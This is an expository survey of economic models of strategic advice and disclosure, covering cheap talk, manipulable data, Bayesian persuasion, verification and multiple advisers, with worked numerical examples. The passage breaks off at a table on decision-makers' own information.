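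Credulous listeners can deter exaggeration in a similar way. If the decision-maker might take a claim literally, a wild exaggeration by an adviser with a small bias could push her past the action he wants. Kartik shows that a one-in-five chance of meeting such a listener has the same weight as k = 0.25, although the adviser then loses least by claiming the action he wants rather than the truth.

He also assumes that the adviser can stay silent without penalty and always wants the decision-maker to think the state is as high as possible. In the equilibrium he studies, the decision-maker takes silence to mean the worst state, so no adviser gains by staying silent. Advisers report the truth as the penalty for lying becomes very large, as in the unravelling argument, but when it falls close to zero they all claim the highest state and convey nothing.

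### When some advisers are better at manipulation

In Kartik's model, the decision-maker can correct for exaggeration because she knows how much the adviser loses by it. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies people who differ in what they would report if nothing were at stake and in how easily they can inflate that report. A high report could then come from someone who would have reported a high value anyway or from someone who can inflate easily.

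For example, suppose a school uses a test mark to estimate each student's ability, which has a variance of 1 across students. Each mark is the student's ability plus β times her skill at gaming the test, where β is the weight the school puts on marks. If every student has the same gaming skill, the school can work out each student's ability exactly by subtracting the same amount from every mark. If half the students have a gaming skill of 2 and the other half have 0, the school can't tell how much to subtract from each mark.

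The school's best weight is then 1/(1 + β²), where β is the weight students respond to. The two weights are equal at 0.68, and the school's expected squared error is 0.32. If the other half of the students also reach a skill of 2, the error returns to zero. Knowledge of how to game the test therefore increases the school's error when only some students have it.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that the school would do better by committing to a lower weight. The best weight here is 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29. Near 0.68, a small cut in the weight hardly affects how well the school uses the marks it has, but noticeably reduces manipulation. The commitment is hard to keep, because once students game the test less, their marks would justify a weight of 0.74. Competition can make it impossible, because a bank that gives credit data less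 weight than the data justify will lose out to banks that don't.

Marks become less informative because students know how well they can game the test. If they didn't know how good they were at gaming it, they would all choose to inflate their marks by the same amount, and the school could subtract it. *Muddled Information* finds that when the stakes are higher, reports reveal more about people's skill at manipulation and less about what they would otherwise have reported. Showing the reports to additional observers raises the stakes, so it can leave the original observers less well informed.

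### Blurring the report

A decision-maker who can't commit to giving data less weight may gain from seeing less of it. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, studies an intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, that sees several facts about a person and passes on only a score.

Suppose a bank wants to predict creditworthiness, which has a variance of 1. Borrowers can manipulate their card use, and their skill at doing so also has a variance of 1. They can't manipulate the length of their credit history, but it measures creditworthiness with an error variance of 1. The table compares the linear rules that Ball considers.

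| What the bank does | Weight on card use | Weight on history | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees both facts | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.205 |
| Sees only the best score | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.193 |
| Sees both and commits to a rule | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

The score puts less weight on card use, so borrowers manipulate it less, and more weight on history, which keeps the score right on average. If the bank could see the two facts separately, it would return to its original weights, and borrowers would manipulate more. With only one fact, the bank could undo any change in that fact's weight by rescaling the score, so this method needs at least two facts.

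Blurring the report limits what the bank knows without making the borrower less informed, and it works by changing how the borrower behaves. Ball assumes that she doesn't observe her own creditworthiness, but the equilibria he constructs would still be equilibria if she did.

Ball cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which a rule designed to account for manipulation outperformed one that ignored it. But the experiment tested a rule that the decision-maker had committed to, so it doesn't show that hiding data from the decision-maker helps.

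Whitmeyer gives an example in which the blur is random. A branch is viable with probability 2/3, and its manager knows whether it is. Head office wants to close the branch only if it isn't viable. The manager gains 2 if the branch stays open and 1 if he makes the right investment decision, which is to buy new equipment only if the branch is viable.

If head office sees a branch manager's investment and treats it as proof that the branch is viable, a manager with a failing branch will invest too, because he gives up 1 to gain 2. Head office therefore learns nothing, keeps every branch open and is right two times in three. A middle manager could instead report "fine" to head office whenever the branch manager invests, and "fine" or "bad" with equal chance when he doesn't. Investing in a failing branch would then raise its chance of survival only from a half to one, which is worth 1 to the branch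 manager and costs him 1. He would therefore be willing to be honest, and head office would make the right choice five times in six.

The same method works in the original A/B/C example when the penalty is too small to deter lies. Suppose k is 0.6 and the fine adviser reports to an intermediary, who always recommends acting if the report is A, never if it is C, and 40% of the time if it is B. In state B, the adviser gets 0.4 if he reports honestly and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if he falsely reports A, so he gains nothing by lying. The decision-maker follows the recommendation and gets 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.28, compared with 0.1 if she hears him directly and 0.4 with the coarse adviser. Using the intermediary recovers only part of what she loses from the fine adviser's extra knowledge, because she has to act in B often enough to keep him honest.

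### False words and false beliefs

If almost every job reference calls the candidate "excellent", an employer who knows this isn't fooled by the word, but might wrongly reject a candidate whose referee honestly wrote "good". Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, therefore separate the cost of *lying*, which rises with the distance between what the adviser says and what the language prescribes, from the cost of *deception*, which rises with the error in the decision-maker's resulting belief.

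In one model, language is imperfect, so even a literally true report contains some noise. The adviser knows the noise, but the decision-maker doesn't. Suppose the state and the noise each have a variance of 1 and the adviser knows the state exactly. He always wants the decision-maker to believe that the state is higher.

| Weight on lying | Weight on deception | Average exaggeration | Decision-maker's expected loss |
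|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.1 | 0.01 |

A heavier penalty for lying reduces exaggeration but makes reports less informative, because the adviser sticks to the literal language, including its noise. A penalty for deception encourages him to correct for the noise, and the decision-maker can subtract the average exaggeration. As the severity of the penalty for lying approaches zero, she learns almost everything, but his exaggerations and total penalty grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel point out that a real adviser would probably refuse to speak in that position.

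In this model, the decision-maker always gains from an adviser with more precise information. With both weights at 1, her expected loss is 0.63 if the adviser's estimate of the state has an error variance of 1, and 0.28 if he knows the state exactly. Whatever the state, the adviser gains equally from raising her belief, so knowing more doesn't give him new occasions to mislead her. Bertomeu and Cheynel also find that the best lying cost, taking the adviser's costs into account, is higher when his information is more precise.

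In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) considers advisers who report against a private standard, such as an analyst's valuation model or an auditor's internal score. The adviser loses something by departing from that standard, which may differ from the truth. When this loss is very small, advisers can again reveal nearly everything they know by exaggerating hugely, but when it is zero, the model becomes cheap talk. Kartik found the opposite as the loss from lying approaches zero, because his model limits how high a claim can be.

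Bertomeu's results suggest that stricter enforcement isn't always better. If a standard is noisy, strong pressure to follow it makes advisers pass on its errors. When the adviser and the decision maker want nearly the same thing, both prefer cheap talk alone to cheap talk combined with a formal standard.

### Advisers who want to look competent

An adviser's reputation can also suffer if he turns out to be wrong. That risk may discourage lies, but also honest reports that are likely to look mistaken. In 2006, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen studied advisers who care about seeming well informed.

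Suppose an engineer inspects a bridge that has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. An unnecessary repair costs the owner 1 and a missed flaw costs her 3. The engineer cares only about how competent he seems once the bridge's true condition is known. His ability is equally likely to be high or low, and neither he nor the owner knows which.

If engineers are right 70% of the time on average, a flaw that an engineer finds has only a 37% chance of being real. He is more likely to look competent if he reports that the bridge is sound, so he hides the finding. But the owner would want to repair the bridge if the chance of a flaw were above 25%. Honest reports would have reduced her expected loss from 0.6 to 0.42. Instead she learns nothing, and it stays at 0.6.

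If average accuracy rises to 90%, a flaw the adviser finds has a 69% chance of being real. He now reports it, and the owner's expected loss falls to 0.14. In this example, he is willing to report surprising findings once his average accuracy is at least 80%, the prior probability that the bridge is sound. Greater accuracy helps the owner because it makes his findings more reliable and makes him willing to report them.

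The owner can still do worse when her engineer has more detailed knowledge. Suppose the 90% engineer also runs a second test, which confirms 70% of the real flaws he finds and never confirms a false alarm. Its result doesn't depend on his ability. Without this test, he reports every flaw he finds because he can't tell strong findings from weak ones. When he runs it, a flaw he finds but can't confirm has a 40% chance of being real, so he keeps quiet about it, although the owner would want it repaired. Her expected loss rises from 0.14 to 0.22.

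Concern for reputation doesn't always make advisers cautious. Liu and Sanyal (2011), in *When Second Opinions Hurt*, cite work by Gilat Levy in which advisers contradict the common view too often to look clever. In Liu and Sanyal's own model, experts know how competent they are, and a government asks one of them whether to start a reform. If the government later receives bad news and cancels the reform, it never learns whether the expert was wrong. This protects less competent experts from being found out, so they recommend reform more often than they would if the government always learned whether they were right.

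The later news can then leave the government worse off, particularly when less competent experts know little and the news is only moderately reliable. The harm comes from the government's own extra information, not the expert's. Liu and Sanyal suggest the government might do better to commit to ignoring the news, or to let someone with different preferences decide.

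## What if the adviser fixes in advance what it will reveal?

Under Bayesian persuasion, the adviser commits to a reporting rule before it learns the facts, whereas fines and reputations can discourage it from lying afterward. The decision-maker knows the rule, so she knows how much weight to give each report. But the adviser picks the rule that suits it best, and more access to evidence gives it more rules to pick from.

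### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) illustrates this with a judge who must convict or acquit a defendant. The defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report whatever they show.

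If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, which is 70% of cases, the same as with no investigation.

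The judge isn't fooled. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that half of the people she convicts are innocent. Bayes' rule only requires that her beliefs after the investigation average out to her belief before it. The prosecutor gains nothing from a belief below 0.5, and no more from a belief of 0.9 than from one of 0.5. He therefore leaves her either at 0.5 or certain of innocence:

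0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

If the chance of guilt were p, for any p below one half, the same method would give the prosecutor a conviction rate of 2p. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general solution starts from a graph of the adviser's payoff against the decision-maker's belief. The graph's *concave closure* is the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. Its height at the decision-maker's prior belief is the highest payoff that any rule can give the adviser.

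### When the adviser's knowledge is worth nothing

Suppose the prosecutor's best forensic test is imperfect but equally accurate for guilty and innocent defendants. He can make its results less informative, for example by leaving some questions out. The table shows what happens when he chooses the rule that suits him best.

| Accuracy of the best test | Convictions | Judge is right | Judge would be right if she saw the result |
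|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 42% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 56% | 70% | 90% |
| 100% | 60% | 70% | 100% |

With the 80% test, for example, the prosecutor incriminates everyone the test points to and one in five of those it clears. Better tests get him more convictions, but they never make the judge right more often than she would be with no evidence.

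The decision-maker gets only what she would have got alone, however much the adviser can learn, whenever there are two actions, he always wants her to act, she wouldn't act without advice, and he can add noise freely. Any rule he chooses then amounts to recommending that she act or not. If she strictly gained from following his recommendations, she would strictly prefer acting when he told her to act. He could then say "act" slightly more often and she would still follow his advice, which would make him better off. His best rule therefore leaves her with no gain.

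Ichihashi (2019) proves this result in *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion*. The result also holds for a decision-maker who would have acted without advice, because the adviser then has no reason to change her mind.

The judge could do better by committing to a stricter standard, such as convicting only if guilt is at least 75% likely. With a perfect test, the prosecutor can then incriminate only 10 of the 70 innocent defendants, and she is right 90% of the time. With the 90% test, she is right 88% of the time. The 80% test can never show that guilt is more than 63% likely, so she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. The prosecutor's knowledge now helps her, but only if she is willing to acquit people she thinks are probably guilty.

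The adviser's knowledge can also be valuable when there are more than two actions. Suppose a company is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and investors set its share price at the value they expect. If the manager's bonus is the square of the price, his expected bonus is 0.5 if he reveals the value and 0.25 if he reveals nothing. He reveals everything, and investors' expected squared error falls from 0.25 to zero. If his bonus is the square root of the price, his expected bonus is 0.5 if he reveals the value and 0.71 if he reveals nothing, so he reveals nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that in general the adviser reveals everything if his payoff is convex in the decision-maker's belief, and nothing if it is concave.

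### When more access makes the decision-maker worse off

In the A/B/C example, the adviser doesn't always want the same action. He and the decision-maker disagree only about B, where he wants her to act.

The coarse adviser can learn only whether the state is A. Under commitment, he still wants the same action as the decision-maker whatever he learns, so he has no reason to make his reports less informative, and she gets 0.4.

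The fine adviser, who can learn the exact state, picks a rule that recommends acting in both A and B. The decision-maker follows the recommendation because A is more likely than B. She gets 0.1, and he gets 0.7, the most that any rule could give him. His wider access to evidence leaves her 0.3 worse off, even though he announces his rule and never breaks it.

The tiny reward that brought her payoff back to 0.4 under disclosure doesn't help when the adviser commits in advance. He chooses what to reveal in both A and B before he knows which will occur, and he would lose 0.3 by separating them.

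Ichihashi gives an example with the same structure and three equally likely states, in which limiting the adviser's information raises the decision-maker's payoff from 0 to 1/3. Ichihashi also solves the general problem when there are two actions. Whenever a limit helps the decision-maker, the best limit is the one she would choose if she controlled what the adviser learned and he picked the action. If she strictly gains from his advice, he must be willing to take each recommended action himself, because otherwise he would make his reports less precise to get the action he preferred.

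Another of his examples could describe an online shop. A product's value to a buyer, compared with her next best option, is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 2. The seller gains 2 from a sale and, because he cares about his reputation, also gains or loses whatever the buyer does. If he can learn the exact value, he recommends the product whenever the value is above −2. A buyer who follows this advice gets 0 on average.

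Suppose a regulator lets the seller learn only whether the value is above −1. When it is below −1, the buyer would lose 2 on average by buying, which cancels out the seller's gain of 2, so he is willing to tell her not to buy. Her expected payoff rises to 0.3, compared with the 0.4 she would get if she knew the value herself. His falls only from 1.6 to 1.5, so their combined payoff rises.

If there are only two possible states and the adviser has a single best rule, limits of this kind can't help, however many actions there are. Ichihashi shows that in this case the adviser would reveal less under any limit than without one.

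### Advisers who know something before they choose the rule

The fine adviser has access to more evidence than the coarse one, but neither has any private knowledge when he picks his rule. Other advisers may, as when a drug company has seen the results of animal tests before it designs a clinical trial. The adviser's choice of rule can then reveal some of what he knows.

Alonso and Câmara (2017), in *On the Value of Persuasion by Experts*, ask whether private knowledge helps the adviser. In one example, a defendant has a secret bank account in country A or country B, holding either legal or corrupt money. All four combinations are equally likely. The prosecutor can investigate the banks of only one country, and the judge convicts only if she is certain of guilt. A prosecutor who doesn't know where the account is looks in the wrong country half the time and gets a conviction in 25% of cases.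 If a private source tells him the country, he gets a conviction in 50% of cases. The judge also gains, because she now convicts every guilty defendant instead of half of them, and still convicts no innocent ones.

The prosecutor benefits from private knowledge here because his investigations are limited. Alonso and Câmara prove that this knowledge would never help him if he could run an investigation that revealed everything. He could then design a single rule, without the knowledge, that reproduced whatever he would have done with it.

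Private knowledge can even hurt the adviser and help the decision-maker. Suppose the prosecutor in the first example already knows whether the defendant is guilty. In one equilibrium, he runs the same investigation as before whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so the judge learns nothing from his choice and is right 70% of the time. In another, he runs a perfect investigation, because if he ran a weaker one, the judge would treat anything short of proof of guilt as a sign of innocence. She is then always right, and his conviction rate falls from 60% to 30%. Alonso and Câmara suggest that a retailer that could let customers learn everything about a product may prefer sales staff who know little, because expert staff would make it harder for the retailer to hide information.

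The cost of an investigation may depend on whether it finds good or bad news. A drug company has to pay for other treatment if patients in its trial don't recover, while a start-up might pay its engineers a bonus for each feature that works. In *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, Jiang (2024) studies an adviser who has a private hint about which of two states is true, then pays for a public experiment to persuade the decision-maker to act.

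If good news costs no more than bad news, or only somewhat more, an adviser with a favourable hint runs a more revealing experiment than he would if everyone knew his hint. This shows his confidence, because an adviser with a worse hint wouldn't want to take the same risk, and the decision-maker learns more as a result. If good news is much more expensive, the confident adviser expects to pay for it more often, so he is less keen on a revealing experiment. Advisers with different hints may then all choose the same experiment, and in some of these equilibria the decision-maker learns less than she would from an adviser with no hint.

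In the cases Jiang compares, the decision-maker's payoff is the same whether she learns more or less. She has two actions, and the adviser always wants her to take the same one, so he gives her just enough evidence to make her choose it, and she gains nothing. Her payoff changes only if she can commit to a stricter standard of evidence, as a drug regulator might. The adviser's private information then tends to help her when bad news is more expensive to obtain than good news, and can hurt her when good news is much more expensive.

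### When the decision-maker can check

Advice that would otherwise be worthless to a decision-maker may help her if she can check the facts herself. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026) consider an adviser who wants people to accept something, such as a new product. The adviser commits to a public report, and each person who hears it can then pay to learn the truth.

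Suppose the product has a 25% chance of being good, and a consumer loses 1 by buying a bad product or rejecting a good one. Her cost of checking is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, and she checks when that cost is less than her chance of being wrong. The table uses Lukyanov and Safaryan's formulas to give her expected loss, including what she spends on checking. In the last column, the firm pays 2.5 times the variance of consumers' beliefs after they hear its report, so a more informative report costs more.

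| Highest cost of checking | No report | Free report | Costly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.83 | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.073 | 0.188 |

When nobody can check the product, the report doesn't help consumers, as in the judge's case. When checking costs up to 0.83, the firm still uses the same kind of rule, telling half of consumers the product is bad and leaving the rest thinking it has a 50% chance of being good. But the report now helps, because consumers who know the product is bad don't need to check it.

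If the highest cost of checking falls to 0.5, every consumer who thinks the product is 50% likely to be good after seeing the report will check. A firm that can report for free therefore gives stronger evidence. After a favourable report, the product is now 71% likely to be good, which discourages some consumers from checking, and consumers' expected loss falls to 0.073.

A firm that has to pay for its report stops reporting, because persuading people who will check anyway is no longer worth the expense. The share of consumers who check rises from 30% to 50%, but the share who make the wrong decision also rises, from 10% to 12.5%. Cheaper checking leaves both consumers and the firm worse off. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that this can happen for any prior too low for people to accept without more evidence, even when people differ slightly in how much evidence they need.

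The result depends on reporting being costly for the adviser and on consumers being able to choose only a perfect check or no check. Lukyanov and Safaryan contrast it with a 2023 model by Matysková and Montes, in which reporting costs the adviser nothing and the decision-maker can choose how much to learn. In that model, cheaper checking never hurts the decision-maker when there are two states and two actions.

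### When can an adviser commit?

The prosecutor would like to break his rule whenever the investigation clears a defendant, so the judge needs a reason to believe he won't. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Prosecutors would report incriminating evidence anyway, so the ruling in effect makes them report everything. But the ruling also covers evidence they didn't plan to find, such as an unexpected witness, so a real prosecutor has less control than the one in the model.

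Commitment is also plausible when others can see the test. Leading medical journals consider a randomised trial for publication only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, and a drinks company that runs a public taste test can't hide the result. A school that adopts a coarse grading scale commits to revealing less than its teachers know about each student. A rule is harder to rely on when nobody outside can check it, which may be true of a developer's rules for what its AI assistant will report.

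Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the adviser doesn't have to promise to report every result. The same outcomes are possible if he can hide results but not fake them and the decision-maker knows which tests he ran, because she can treat a missing result as a bad one. The prosecutor's advantage therefore comes from choosing an investigation that can't distinguish all of the innocent from the guilty. If he always knew the truth and could prove it, the judge would take silence as a sign of innocence and always be right. In other cases, such as the buyer and seller that Ali and colleagues studied, an adviser who knows everything may be able to get almost the same outcome without any commitment.

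An adviser may also be able to commit only partly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a central bank whose official report a political leader can sometimes replace with a message of their choice. The firms that read the report can't tell whether it has been replaced.

<br>

Suppose the prosecutor's rule holds only 80% of the time, and that otherwise his office reports "guilty". He can compensate by incriminating two in seven innocent defendants under the rule instead of three in seven. The judge still convicts 60% of defendants and is still right 70% of the time. In a setting like the one in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a partly credible adviser may therefore do as well as a fully credible one. If the rule held less than 57% of the time, even a perfect investigation couldn't persuade the judge, and she would acquit everyone.

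Neither adviser in the A/B/C example needs to commit. Each one's best rule recommends the action he wants, whatever he learns, so he would never want to break it. The payoffs under commitment therefore match those in the best cheap-talk equilibria.

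## Do the answers change when advisers choose what to learn or when there are several of them?

In most of the cases so far, the adviser got his information without effort. Real advisers often have to work for it, as when an analyst reads the accounts or a lawyer looks for witnesses. How hard an adviser works depends on how he can use what he finds, so the rules of communication affect how much he learns as well as how much he says.

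### Disagreement as a reason to work

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser who has to work to find evidence and can hide it but not fake it. He and the decision-maker both want the decision, a number, to be as close as possible to the true state, but they start with different opinions about what that state is likely to be. Each knows about the disagreement, and neither treats the other's opinion as evidence.

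For example, she might expect the state to be 0 while he expects it to be 1, each with a variance of 1. Research may produce a measurement whose error also has a variance of 1. After seeing it, each would move halfway from their original opinion to the measurement, so the gap between the numbers they want would shrink from 1 to 0.5.

Any adviser with these preferences gains 0.5 from a measurement that both sides see, because it makes the decision more accurate. This adviser gains another 0.75, because he expects the evidence to bring the decision maker closer to his view. If he can hide the measurement, he has a further reason to look for one. He hides results that would move her moderately far from his opinion, so when he shows nothing, she chooses a number below 0. He dislikes that number and can avoid it only by finding something to show.

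Suppose it costs an adviser 1.5p² to succeed with probability p, where p is at most 0.8. A like-minded adviser succeeds 17% of the time and reveals everything. The decision-maker estimates that this reduces her expected loss from 1 to 0.92. The adviser who disagrees with her succeeds 55% of the time. She expects him to hide about a third of what he finds, but she still estimates that her expected loss falls to 0.78.

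If an adviser's chance of learning something were fixed, a decision maker would do best with a like-minded adviser. Che and Kartik prove that when the adviser chooses how hard to work, some disagreement is always better than none, because a slight disagreement makes the adviser work harder and leads to very little hiding.

A conflict of interest is less useful than a difference of opinion. An adviser who just wants the decision-maker to choose a higher number doesn't expect evidence to win her over, so his only extra motive to gather it is to avoid the suspicion she would feel if he stayed silent. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, a small conflict of this kind leaves the decision-maker worse off than no conflict, but a large one can leave her better off.

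Letting the adviser decide weakens his motive to learn, because he no longer has to persuade anyone. In the example, a measurement that both sides see is worth 1.25 to him if the decision maker chooses but 0.5 if he does. The earlier argument for delegating to an expert took his knowledge as given.

### Freedom to hide as a reason to look

Some advisers want only to make the decision-maker as confident as possible that, say, a project is good. If such an adviser had to reveal everything he found, he would gain nothing from research on average, because Bayes' rule implies that her average belief after seeing the results equals her belief beforehand. Being able to hide bad results gives him a reason to do research.

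Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, study what happens when hiding evidence carries a penalty. The table applies their model to a project that is equally likely to be good or bad, with evidence that is right 90% of the time. Searching hard enough to find evidence with probability x lowers the adviser's payoff by 0.175x².

| Penalty for hiding | Adviser finds evidence | Adviser hides bad evidence | Decision-maker's expected loss |
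|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | never | 0.090 |
| 0.07 | 94% | 57% of the time | 0.107 |
| 0.1 | 86% | always | 0.130 |
| 0.2 | 45% | always | 0.203 |
| 0.4 or more | 0% | has none to hide | 0.250 |

With the lowest penalty, the adviser always investigates and never hides anything. If he stayed silent, the decision maker would put the chance that the project is good at only 15%, compared with 50% on average when he shows her evidence.

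A higher penalty makes the adviser less willing to hide bad evidence, so he gains less from research and does less of it. The decision-maker then has more reason to think that a silent adviser found nothing, so she reads silence less harshly, which makes hiding more attractive again. Xu and Suen prove that a higher penalty always reduces research and that, when the cost of research is quadratic, as here, it also makes the adviser hide bad evidence more often and leaves the decision-maker worse off. If the amount of research were fixed, a higher penalty would only reduce hiding.

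Mandatory disclosure can have a similar effect. Xu and Suen cite work by Dahm, Gonzales and Porteiro in which forcing drug companies to publish their trial results deters them from running trials. But the prosecutor in the previous section investigates even though he has to report everything, because he gains only if the judge's belief passes a threshold.

### Choosing which test to run

An adviser may also choose what kind of evidence to look for. In 2019, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz studied an adviser who privately chooses a test and can hide the result. They found that he chooses the test that makes his silence look worst.

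The adviser gains from a test by hiding its bad results. The more he gains this way, the more bad news his silence hides, and the less favourably the decision-maker reads it. In the Dye model with a 75% chance of evidence, she responds to silence with 0.35 if she expects the rough test, which shows only whether the state is above 0.5. He would then switch to the exact test, because whenever he got a result it would give him an average of 0.561, compared with 0.55 from the rough one. If she expects the exact test, she responds to silence with 0.333, and he has no reason to switch back.

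Both prefer the exact test here. Lichtig and Weksler show more generally that when one available test is more informative than all the others, the adviser picks it, and it is also best for the decision-maker.

When the tests can't be ranked, he may pick a bad one. Suppose one test shows only whether the state is above 1/3. Another shows the exact state above 0.4 but can't tell lower states apart. With the second test, her expected loss would be 0.037, almost the same as with the exact test. But he picks the first test, because silence leads to 0.333 with it and 0.336 with the second. Her expected loss is then 0.056.

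### Research before cheap talk

Bias can make an adviser who is free to lie do more research than the decision-maker would do herself, as the customer survey example from Argenziano and colleagues shows.

Suppose each customer costs 0.009 to ask. A decision-maker who did the survey herself would stop at two, because asking a third would reduce her loss by only 0.0083. An adviser with a bias of 0.05 may ask three. If the decision-maker expects him to ask three, she responds to his report with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. These responses would not fit his estimates well if he secretly stopped at two, and his loss would rise by 0.01, which is more than the 0.009 he would save.

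If she can see how many customers he asked, she can get him to do even more research by threatening to ignore him if he asks fewer than she wants. The threat is credible because cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which his messages carry no information and she ignores them. She can get him to ask up to seven customers, which reduces her loss to 0.019.

### How one adviser affects another

A second adviser may reveal what the first one hides. In the A/B/C example with verifiable disclosure, the decision-maker got 0.1 in the equilibrium where the fine adviser stayed silent in both A and B. Suppose another adviser also knows the state and never wants her to act. He would prove that the state was B whenever it occurred, so she would act only in A and get 0.4.

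Advisers often have different evidence, though, so each has to guess what the others will report. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when two people disagree, each expects new information to bring the other's view closer to his own, and better information to bring it closer still.

For example, suppose an adviser's private evidence tells him that a project has only a 20% chance of being good. If he hides it, the decision-maker will put the chance at 50%. She will then hear from another adviser, whose honest test is right 80% of the time. The first adviser expects a good result with probability 0.32, which would raise her belief to 80%, and a bad result with probability 0.68, which would lower it to 20%:

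0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2 ≈ 0.39

He therefore expects her belief to fall from 50% to 39% on average. With a test that is right 90% of the time, he would expect it to fall to 31%. If he showed his evidence, she would share his view, and he would expect her belief to stay at 20% on average.

Hiding the evidence therefore raises her expected belief by 0.3 if he is the only adviser and by 0.19 if there is another. If the penalty for hiding it is 0.2, he hides it when he is alone and discloses it when there is another adviser.

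The effect reverses when disclosure is costly. Suppose his evidence instead puts the chance that the project is good at 80%, and showing it costs 0.2. If he were the only adviser, showing it would raise her belief from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.3, so he would show it. With another adviser present, he expects the other's report to raise her belief to 61% even if he stays silent. Showing his evidence then gains him only 0.19, which is less than the cost, so he withholds it.

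These calculations hold the decision-maker's response to silence fixed. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) proves that the pattern remains when her response adjusts. When the other advisers disclose more, each adviser discloses more if hiding is costly and less if disclosure is costly. If neither is costly, the others don't affect his choice, because he sends the message that makes her most favourable to him. These results hold whichever way the other advisers lean, because the others move her belief towards his own in either case.

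An extra adviser always helps the decision-maker when hiding evidence is costly or when neither hiding nor disclosing it is, but can hurt her when disclosure is costly. In one of Kartik and colleagues' examples, a single adviser discloses both strong and weak evidence in his favour, and her expected loss is 0.1864. When she adds an adviser with the opposite bias, at no cost to herself, each adviser discloses only his strongest evidence, and her expected loss rises slightly to 0.19.

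When disclosure is costly, a better informed adviser can also be harmful. With two advisers, the decision-maker may end up worse off when one of them becomes more likely to have evidence, because the other then discloses less. The same improvement would help her if that adviser were her only one. Lower disclosure costs can also hurt her when she has two advisers.

These results assume that each adviser's payoff rises in proportion to the decision maker's belief and that errors in the advisers' evidence are independent. If two opposed advisers each have either the same piece of evidence or none, each discloses less than he would alone, even when disclosure is free. When both are silent, the second adviser may be hiding evidence that favours the first. The decision maker therefore draws a less unfavourable conclusion from the first adviser's silence, which lets him hide more.

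### Why one researcher can be better than two

Each adviser also has less reason to do research when there is another adviser. If he finds nothing, the decision-maker suspects him of hiding something. He knows he isn't, and he expects the other adviser's report to correct some of that suspicion, so finding nothing hurts him less.

In Xu and Suen's example with a penalty of 0.1, a single adviser finds evidence 86% of the time. If the decision-maker adds an adviser with the opposite bias and the same costs, each finds evidence only 48% of the time, and both hide anything unfavourable. The chance that at least one finds evidence falls to 73%, and the decision-maker's expected loss rises from 0.130 to 0.165.

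In Xu and Suen's calculations, one adviser is better than two only when the cost of research is moderate. If it is very low, both advisers investigate fully and reveal everything. If it is very high, each does little research with or without the other, and two sources are better than one. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, find more generally that advisers do less research when others do more, and that the decision-maker may prefer a single biased expert to two with opposite biases.

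### Several advisers who can lie

The direction of bias matters more under cheap talk. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, consider two perfectly informed experts who speak in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps the decision-maker if both lean the same way, but always helps if they lean in opposite directions.

Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, study news sources that know the facts and lose more by telling bigger lies. A second source with the opposite bias can restrain the first, but it can also add its own distortions. Sanesi and Vaccari show that adding the second source helps the audience if that source loses enough by lying, because it then makes few misleading claims while still limiting how much the first can mislead.

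Sanesi and Vaccari's comparison of one source with two depends on the choice of equilibrium. A sufficiently sceptical audience can learn almost everything from a single source, so adding another could make it worse off. They therefore use the same test to select an equilibrium in both cases. Under this test, competition always helps the audience when the two sources are mirror images of each other. It can still lower total welfare, because it may prevent distorted reports that would have benefited the source more than they harmed the audience.

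These results don't contradict those on costly disclosure, because Sanesi and Vaccari's sources pay only for false reports.

### When the decision-maker knows more

In a 2010 study of cheap talk, Moreno de Barreda found that a decision-maker who has information of her own may receive less advice as a result.

Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and a decision maker wants to choose a number close to its value. Her adviser's evidence is right 75% of the time, and he wants a number 0.24 higher than she does. He gains from exaggerating only if it raises her choice by less than twice this difference, or 0.48. Without information of her own, she chooses 0.25 or 0.75, depending on his report. A lie would raise her choice by 0.5, so he is honest. If she also has a test that is right 65% of the time, she relies less on his report, and a lie would raise her choice by only 0.47.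 He would then exaggerate, so she can no longer believe him.

| Accuracy of her own test | Is the adviser's report informative? | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
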